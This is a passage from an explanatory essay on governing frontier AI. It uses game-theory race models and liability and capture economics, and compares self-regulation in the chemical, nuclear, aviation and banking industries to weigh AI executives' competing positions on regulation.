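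Executives' beliefs can also shape their choice of business. Amodei left OpenAI and helped found a company that sells caution as part of its product. His commercial interests now match his opinions partly because he chose the business to fit them. Huang had been selling chips for decades before anyone asked him about extinction, so his financial stake in the answer came first. That is a reason to be more suspicious of his estimate of zero than of Amodei's 25%, but it is not evidence that either number is wrong.

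## What economic theory predicts about competition, liability and capture

Whatever Amodei and Huang stand to gain, their arguments rest on claims that economists have studied in other industries. These include the claims that competition pushes companies to cut corners and that lawsuits restrain them. Economic models can show the conditions under which each claim would hold, but not how AI companies will behave.

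### Two developers and a safety delay

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can wait or launch early. If both wait, each earns $6 billion. A company that launches early takes $4 billion of business from a rival that waits, but every early launch also costs each company $2 billion on average, because accidents damage trust in the whole industry. These numbers are illustrative. The table gives A's profit first and B's second, in billions of dollars.

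| | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A launches early** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

A earns more by launching early, whatever B does. If B waits, A earns $8 billion instead of $6 billion, and if B launches early, A earns $2 billion instead of nothing. B faces the same payoffs, so both launch early. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can earn more by changing only its own choice. Each earns $2 billion, but would have earned $6 billion if both had waited.

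A law changes the result if the expected penalty for launching early exceeds the $2 billion gain. If a regulator catches only half of violations, the fine must therefore exceed $4 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, which is far too little on these numbers. A power to block the launch works whatever the size of the fine, because it removes the option of launching early.

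The figures in the table can also support the case for self-governance. A and B will presumably finish more models, and each could promise to wait for as long as the other does. A company that broke the promise would gain $2 billion once and then lose $4 billion in every later round, because both would go back to launching early. Keeping the promise pays if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. But each company has to be able to see whether the other has cut its safety work short, which is why outside evaluators matter even to a voluntary pledge. And the promise fails when the danger is greatest, because if the companies believe that whoever first builds a self-improving AI will leave the rest behind, they will not expect another round.

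Huang would probably reject these numbers. If each early launch cost every company $5 billion instead of $2 billion, A would earn $5 billion by launching alone and $6 billion by waiting, so it would wait even without a law. The case for a law therefore depends on the assumption that a company gains more business from an early launch than it loses from the resulting accidents.

### A rival beyond the reach of the law

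We can add a third developer, C, in a country where the law does not apply. C also starts with $6 billion, and the other rules stay the same, so a company that launches early takes $4 billion from each rival that waits.

| Law | Who launches early | A and B earn, each | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 0 | 0 |
| $3 billion penalty on A and B | All three | −3 | 0 |
| $7 billion penalty on A and B | Only C | 0 | 12 |
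| $7 billion penalty on all three | Nobody | 6 | 6 |

A penalty of $3 billion would have been enough to deter two developers. With three, each gains $6 billion by launching early, because there are two rivals to take business from or lose it to, so the penalty makes A and B poorer without stopping them. The larger penalty stops A and B from launching early, which cuts the number of early launches from three to one. But the two earn no more than they did without a law, while C earns $12 billion.

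This is roughly what Sacks fears from China, and it is also why Amodei wants a law that binds every developer. Whether the example supports Sacks or Amodei depends on how the risk grows with the number of early launches. If each early launch brings its own chance of an accident, one is much safer than three, and a law that covers only A and B is worth having. But if a single reckless developer can do all the damage that three would do, that law would leave A and B with a loss of $4 billion each and make the world no safer.

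C's strength matters too. If its models are many months behind, it will take much less than $4 billion from each rival.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

In the table, a company either waits or launches early. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models developers who choose how careful to be as *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

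A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. Its cost is the added risk of disaster in the races it wins, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

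*s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

This holds while *µ* is less than *en*. Above that level, capability matters so much more than haste that every team chooses full safety. With *µ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Full enmity, capabilities unknown | Full enmity, all capabilities known | Half enmity, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
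| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |

In the model, a third team makes the race more dangerous, as in the payoff table, and less hostility makes it safer. The direction of these effects is more informative than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for the AI industry.

The middle column shows, more surprisingly, that when teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind. This complicates proposals that developers publish comparable capability scores, such as OpenAI's perplexity figures, because rivals can use the scores to see how close they are. The model does not cover reports on a company's precautions, because its teams cannot verify one another's safety or make a deal about it.

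The model also contains no law, but one can add a legal minimum level of safety. If two teams with full enmity and unknown capabilities must both keep *s* at 0.9 or above, each would prefer to go lower, so both stay at the minimum, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. If the law binds only one team, the other does best by setting *s* at about 0.75. It then wins about 64% of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is about 20%.

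So in this version, a law that covers only one of the two developers still removes more than half of the danger. The unregulated developer needs only a small edge over its careful rival, and it has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. This supports Amodei's position, but only if the unregulated developer believes in the danger. If it saw no risk, it would take no precautions, win more than 99% of the races and cause a disaster every time it won.

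The result also depends on there being only one winner. Several developers now sell similar AI models and either make a profit or hope to, so finishing second does not yet mean losing. The pressure to cut corners should therefore be weaker than the theoretical model implies.

### What lawsuits can deter

Huang's answer to the race is that a company that launches something dangerous will face the courts. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the legal economist Steven Shavell identifies four conditions that determine whether the threat of liability after an accident is enough or regulation is needed beforehand.

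Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does. This is often true of AI developers, who have the model and the test results. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must check careful and careless companies alike.

Regulation has the advantage over liability when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims might never sue. Hugging Face could find out whose agents had attacked it, but someone who loses savings to a fraud that used an unidentified model would not know which company to sue. And if an accident costs ten million people $20 each, few will bother to sue.

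A hypothetical developer has assets of $10 billion, and an accident with its model would do $100 billion of damage, more than the developer could pay. The chance of an accident is 2%, and a precaution would lower it to 1%.

For society, the precaution prevents $1 billion of expected damage (1% of $100 billion), so it is worth buying at any price below that. But the company can lose no more than the $10 billion it has. It saves an expected $100 million and will refuse the precaution at any higher price. If there is only an even chance that victims will sue successfully, it will pay no more than $50 million. In general, a company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize

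*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance of a lawsuit, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Once *h* exceeds *y*, further harm makes no difference to the company. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls such a company "judgment proof".

The limit also affects whether a company takes the risk at all. If launching the model without the precaution earns $1 billion and creates $2 billion of expected damage to others, society is better off without the launch. But the company expects to pay only $200 million in damages, so it goes ahead. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

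These calculations assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take the care the court expected. Taking the precaution would then save this developer its whole expected payment of $200 million, so it would spend up to that amount on care, twice as much as under strict liability. That is still only a fifth of what would be worthwhile for society. A court would also have to know which precautions a frontier developer should have taken.

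A developer has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. For the careful version of this company, it would cost at least $1 billion, and nine-tenths of the premium would cover damage that the company would otherwise leave its victims to bear. The law could require developers to buy insurance, and Shavell finds that this works well if insurers can observe how careful a company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, the requirement may make companies less careful, because a fully insured company doesn't bear the losses it causes. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need much the same access as an embedded evaluator.

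Shavell considers other remedies, and each has a flaw. Requiring a minimum level of assets would exclude some companies willing to pay for the expected harm. Criminal penalties, which Huang mentioned, can punish people whose companies cannot pay, but they are costly to impose. Safety regulation is only as good as the rules the regulator chooses, and a company that obeys them still does not pay for the harm it causes.

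Shavell's analysis supports Huang on accidents that victims can trace and a company can pay for, such as a leak of customers' data. It supports a law for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a botnet, unless the developer responsible is extremely rich. Nobody could sue over extinction, because no court or plaintiff would remain. Lawsuits deter small developers least, yet many proposed laws would exempt them.

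Liability and regulation can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives an example in which companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm and the regulator cannot tell which are the most dangerous. Under regulation alone, the best rule requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone does better than that rule, and the best policy combines liability with a lower minimum of $70, which the riskier companies choose to exceed. If they have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, regulation alone is best and liability adds nothing.

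This supports both Amodei's November position and Sacks's objection to letting approval replace liability. But Shavell at first assumed that companies know their own risks. When he dropped that assumption, regulation became more valuable wherever the authority knew of a danger that companies underestimated, because companies do not spend money to avoid lawsuits they do not expect.

### How an industry can profit from its own regulation

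The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits the industry. Government has the power to coerce, which no company has, and companies compete to use it.

Companies in an industry could ask for subsidies, but new companies would soon enter to claim a share. Stigler therefore expected an industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the federal insurer of bank deposits, which had reduced the entry of new banks by 60%. Industries also want rules that weaken substitutes for their products, and sometimes want government help in fixing prices.

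Voters allow rules that favor an industry at their expense because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 200 million customers to five AI companies. Each company gains $200 million, enough to pay a staff of lobbyists, while each customer loses $5, which is hardly worth the time it would take to learn about the rule.

Of the arrangements executives have proposed, licensing is the closest to Stigler's examples, because a regulator that must approve each model also decides who may compete. A transparency law gives an established company much less to capture. An industry-funded body like the one Hassabis proposed would give the industry influence from the start, so Stigler's theory also counts against some forms of self-governance.

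His theory has held up better as an account of how agencies work than of how they begin. The economist Sam Peltzman noted in ProMarket in 2021 that industries had often fought new regulation, including the consumer laws of the Progressive Era and the social regulation of the 1970s. But once a rule exists, the companies it covers usually have a large say in how officials apply it. On this view, Nvidia's opposition to an AI law and a later attempt by the industry to shape that law would both be normal.

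In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states with longer railroad hauls allowed heavier trucks, and concluded that railroads were using weight limits against trucks wherever the two competed on short routes. But such states may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. Stigler also assumed that a rule good for the industry must be bad for the public, but a rule that stopped the two developers in the payoff table from launching early would raise their profits and make everyone safer.

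Capture can also end. Peltzman worked on a White House plan in 1970 and 1971 to open trucking and railroads to more competition. Gerald Ford, who then led the House Republicans, had it dropped because truckers and their union were strong in most districts. As president, Ford revived the idea in 1975, and within about five years the whole plan was law.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a dominant company gains from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost.

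Suppose a large developer sells 100 million subscriptions. A new safety rule adds $1 a year to its cost per subscription and $4 to that of its small rivals. The rivals raise their annual prices by $2. If the large developer matches the increase and keeps its customers, it gains $1 per subscription, or $100 million a year. If prices rose by less than $1, it would earn less than before the rule. Free models that anyone can download make a large price rise harder, which weakens this explanation of why leading developers ask for rules.

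Salop and Scheffman also point out that a mandatory standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. The risk is greatest when a law requires what one company already does. A legislator could check for this risk by asking which developers would have to change their practices.

Their formal model deals with costs that rise with each extra unit sold. Much of the cost of audits and paperwork is fixed, and Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that economists have paid less attention to that case. A fixed cost harms competition by pushing small companies out of the market or discouraging them from entering. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small innovators can, and that the Dodd-Frank banking rules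 of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

Sacks's complaint about a low computing threshold is of this kind. Suppose complying with an AI law costs a developer a fixed $10 million a year. We can compare three hypothetical developers, with and without an exemption for companies below $500 million in revenue, the figure California uses.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
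|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

The exemption fully protects the smallest company but does nothing for the middle one, which pays about 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on $10 million in costs for $2 million in extra revenue, so it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger rival. Duties that increased gradually with revenue would avoid this jump in costs.

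Small companies can also benefit from regulation. Stigler observed that they often have more influence in politics than in the market. The oil import quotas that the government allocated in 1959 equaled 11.4% of daily oil consumption for the smallest refineries and 3.8% for the largest. An exemption for small AI developers might also result from lobbying.

The capture argument also conflicts with the race model. If compliance costs drive out small developers, Stigler would consider that harmful because customers lose the benefits of competition. Armstrong and colleagues would mostly consider it a gain in safety, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge. Someone who wants both strong competition and a slower race therefore needs a rule that restrains developers without reducing their number, such as a minimum safety standard whose compliance costs are proportional to a developer's size.

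### Acting early, before the evidence

Huang's warning against premature regulation and Amodei's fear of acting too late are the two sides of the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cited in June. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in 1980. He wrote that control has become "costly and slow" by the time the harm is apparent, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

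Part of the reason is political. People and institutions adjust to a technology, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups that benefit from its continued use then obstruct effective control. If governments let the industry grow before regulating it, they may have better evidence but also face a stronger lobby against acting on that evidence.

Collingridge wanted society to choose technologies and policies that it could correct if they turned out to be mistakes, but he did not conclude that it should always act early. He also favored keeping several options open, and preferred many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialized, expensive infrastructure. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can correct a mistake by withdrawing the model, which it cannot do after publishing the weights.

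Hayek's objection to central control would apply even if officials could wait for good evidence. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that officials lack the scattered knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessel is sailing half empty. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize on it without needing to know why it is scarce.

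Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge is a strong one against letting a regulator decide which uses of an AI model are worthwhile. Only a hospital knows how much it would lose by waiting three months for a better scheduling system. But Hayek accepted that chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, and whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is largely a scientific question. Prices are little help in judging that risk, because the people the pathogen would harm are not party to the model's sale.

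Hayek's work also gives little support to an industry that wants to plan its own safety collectively. He described the middle way between central planning and competition as "the delegation of planning to organized industries, or, in other words, monopoly", and remarked that few people like it when they see it. His argument for leaving decisions to people on the spot assumes that there are many of them, but a handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge about frontier AI.

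### What waiting is worth

Delaying a law has value when the delay brings better information. Suppose an AI law would cost the economy $10 billion a year. There is a 20% chance that AI poses a danger that the law would prevent and that would otherwise do $30 billion of damage a year. After one year, everyone will know whether the danger is real. The table compares expected costs over ten years, in billions of dollars.

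| Choice | If the damage stops when the law arrives | If the first year's damage continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now, repeal it if the danger is not real | 28 | 28 |
| Wait a year, pass the law only if the danger is real | 24 | 78 |
| Pass a law now that nobody can repeal | 100 | 100 |

Passing the law now costs $10 billion in the first year and, if the danger is real, another $90 billion over the next nine years. With a 20% chance that the danger is real, the expected cost is $28 billion (10 + 0.2 × 90). Waiting avoids the first $10 billion but risks a year of damage, which would cost $30 billion. If a later law can stop further damage, the expected cost of waiting is $24 billion (0.2 × (30 + 90)), slightly less than that of passing the law now.

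Acting early is better when the harm is irreversible. If criminals steal a dangerous model's weights in the first year, no law can get them back, and the damage of $30 billion a year continues for all ten years. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.2 × ($300 billion + $90 billion) = $78 billion, nearly three times the cost of acting. The law would be worth passing despite an 80% chance that it would prove unnecessary.

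However, laws can be hard to reverse too. If officials and the companies that profit from the law can keep it in force permanently, passing it costs $100 billion, and waiting is better in both columns. An expiry date would force Congress to vote again, which addresses Huang's fear of premature regulation without delaying the law.

The calculation assumes that Congress passes the law as soon as the danger is clear, which favors waiting. If Congress needed two more years, the expected cost of waiting would rise to $32 billion even for damage that a law could stop, and acting now would be cheaper. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to use the information gained by waiting.

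The other generous assumption is that a year of waiting settles the question. Advocates of growth could argue that companies learn what goes wrong by releasing products, so a law that blocked releases would delay the evidence. But if developers keep their test results and near misses private, legislators may learn little in that year. Waiting to pass a strict law is therefore easier to defend where a transparency law is already in force.

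## How self-regulation worked in other hazardous industries

AI executives often draw comparisons with other industries. Amodei has compared frontier models to aircraft, cars and medicines, and embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Huang has compared the models to cars and aircraft engines, and Altman has drawn on the control of nuclear material. These industries have long records, and in some of them researchers have measured whether companies that regulated themselves became safer.

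The chemical industry has the best statistics on self-regulation because only some companies joined its voluntary program, and federal law required both members and nonmembers to report their plants' pollution.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

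The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. Each member's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. A decade later the association had still not expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

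King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996, which gave them 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they scored each plant against others like it:

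relative emissions = reported emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

Members' scores did not improve faster than other companies', and in the simpler regressions they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the program had done harm. They also found that companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join.

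The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. But the acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care, so anyone who looked only at the industry's total could have wrongly credited the program for it.

The study could make the program look worse than it was if dirty companies joined because they were struggling to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant leads the whole company to join, its Louisiana plant enters the program for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so any change there is better evidence of what membership does. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001,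 they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of reductions.

### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two economists found a much more favorable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction.

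They attribute the difference to what each kind of improvement is worth to the company. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and preventing one often takes little more than managers' attention. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so the company gained little by reducing them.

The size of the effect on accidents is uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that plants owned by Responsible Care members had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 each year against 1.12. The benefit appears only after a statistical correction for companies' choice of whether to join, and the main estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A second method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some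 accidents, but the 69% estimate is at the high end.

To fix this, the association required certification by outside auditors from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. A likely reason is that the codes prescribed management practices rather than results, so a company could pass its audit and pollute as much as before. The findings are discouraging for the White House Accord, whose main safeguard is auditors hired by the companies.

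Responsible Care did help protect chemical companies' share prices from one another's accidents. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that before Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. The drop was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of the program, and negligible afterwards. This may be partly because members became more open with their neighbors and helped one another respond to emergencies. Members also received fewer planned inspections, according to *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018). Officials therefore gave members more trust without lower emissions to justify it.

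### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better example for supporters of self-regulation. American utilities founded it in December 1979, months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Around 2010, when 26 utilities ran the country's reactors, an INPO team of about 20 people inspected every site every two years. About a third of the team were permanent staff. Utilities lent another third for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two writing its report. On site, it watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how managers found and corrected mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as a box-ticking exercise.

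INPO then gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which the public never saw. Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others then and there.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to earn good grades. Their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged well-run plants less, and a company that left INPO risked losing its cover. According to Reddy, the federal Price-Anderson Act also gives operators a reason to watch one another, because all of them must contribute after a major accident at any plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) counts 94 operating reactors. If an accident did $9.4 billion of damage beyond what private insurance covered, and the bill were split equally among the reactors, owners would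 owe $100 million for each one.

Safety is also directly profitable for nuclear plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who says a plant needs roughly $10 million to recover from even a simple emergency shutdown. A reactor that runs without trouble sells more electricity, so INPO was mostly asking utilities to do what would earn them money. Responsible Care had the same advantage when it asked companies to prevent accidents, but not when it asked them to reduce pollution.

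### The regulator behind INPO

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close. INPO needed that power in its best-known case. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The utility's replies did not satisfy INPO, and more inspections, meetings and letters did not resolve the problems. The NRC then ordered a shutdown. When the utility submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

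Peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, despite the insurance incentives. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people with no stake in the industry who know enough to judge it.

It is hard to tell how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution study, points out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a program at once, there are no outside companies to compare them with. The NRC was also tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island. But not everyone thought the NRC was a strong regulator. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official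 who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

The arrangement is now under strain. In March 2026, the NRC (2026) announced a cut of about 38% in its baseline inspection hours, though it will keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified such cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, many of them Silicon Valley startups, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Among the others, Oklo, which Altman has backed, hoped to join, and an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit.

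INPO's founders joined because they had just watched one company's accident threaten all of them. Neither the startups nor most AI developers have had that experience.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's aviation-style proposal would let government-authorized private testers examine AI models. The FAA has long done something similar. It has too few engineers to check every detail of an airliner's design, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to examine test results and approve parts of the design on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays these employees, and the FAA keeps other decisions for itself.

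Aviation became far safer under a system of this kind. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were making at least ten times as many flights. The accident rate per flight fell by more than 95%. Better engines and navigation account for much of the improvement, but delegation evidently did not prevent it.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false sensor reading.

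The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved MCAS. The panel found that the FAA did not know enough about the system to judge Boeing's work on it (AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, so an engineer could have approved each piece without seeing what they did together. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority, and said the agency lacked the resources and expertise to vet the changes fully (Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., 'Undue Pressure' from Boeing for 737 Max*, 2019).

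A harsher congressional report, by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Business Jet Traveler says the report found that in 2016 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design.

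The crashes and the findings do not prove that delegation is a mistake. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the international panel held that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved. The agency's failure was to depend on Boeing to tell it which risks needed attention. An AI regulator that relied on private testers would need enough experts of its own to notice what a developer had left out.

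### Resident bank examiners

Examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work year-round at the largest American banks. They read internal risk reports and can question managers without waiting for a scheduled examination. A bank cannot send them away, and their agencies can order it to change its conduct. An AI company can send away an evaluator it has invited in, and neither the evaluator nor the evaluator's organization can order the company to change its conduct.

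Even with that authority, examiners can become too close to the bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Staff told him that colleagues deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up, and one said that within three weeks of starting the job they had seen capture set in. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed until it dismissed her in 2012, later released secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to press the bank. She said she had lost her job for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit.

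Interviews and recordings from one office can't show how common the problem is. A 2014 study by the economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues provides a better test, although it did not concern resident examiners. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how each treated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were seeking jobs at the banks. State agencies seemed to worry more about the local economy, and to some extent had fewer resources. An examiner's independence therefore depends partly on the employer's priorities, which for a privately paid evaluator include keeping the client.

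In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary supervision program for large investment banks that relied heavily on the banks' own assessments of their risks. Bear Stearns, one of the participants, badly underestimated its exposure to a fall in house prices and collapsed in March 2008. The commission's chairman ended the program that year and called it "fundamentally flawed".

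### The conditions for success, and whether AI companies meet them

Andrew King, who worked on two of the Responsible Care studies, writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs face outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of regulation, and have a clear and impartial way to check compliance. Comparing INPO with Responsible Care suggests four conditions for effective self-regulation.

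| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 26 utilities around 2010 | 130 to 160 members in an industry of about 1,500 companies |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Bhopal |
| Visible failures | Peers, the insurer and sometimes the NRC saw poor results | Emissions were public, but companies graded their own compliance |
| Credible threat of law | The NRC could close a plant | No regulator enforced the codes |

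Companies in both industries shared a reputation, so that cannot explain why INPO did better. The industries differed most in how many companies they had and in what a regulator could do to a company that ignored its peers.

The AI industry meets the condition of having few firms. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, covers only a handful of well-funded developers because, it argues, the most pressing risks come from them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But a small group of American companies would leave out the Chinese developers.

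The few leading AI companies also compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition among nuclear companies, so a utility could lend an engineer to inspect another's plant and lose little. It is hard to imagine OpenAI lending researchers to inspect Anthropic's training methods, or Anthropic letting them in.

It is less clear whether AI companies share a reputation. A disaster at one would probably bring new laws for all of them. But Anthropic wins business partly by seeming safer than its rivals, so it might gain customers after a rival's accident. Barnett and King's method could test this. If investors mark down other developers' shares after one company's accident, the reputation is shared.

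AI companies are furthest from meeting the condition that failures be visible. A chemical plant's emissions can be measured, and a reactor shutdown is public knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI companies can also keep bad test results to themselves. Even if their chief executives met privately and shared results honestly, they would not know which company's results were concerning without an agreed measure.

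AI companies face a real threat of law, but it is hard to predict. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria" and that Congress was considering many proposals. Trump has since promised not to stifle the industry. A threat improves a company's behavior most when the company knows what would trigger it. The NRC published its rules and kept inspectors at nuclear plants, so a utility could work out what it had to fix.

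AI companies therefore clearly meet only one of the four conditions. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful, arguing from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary programs can make good use of companies' expertise. That is compatible with the evidence here, since the voluntary programs in both industries operated under a public regulator.

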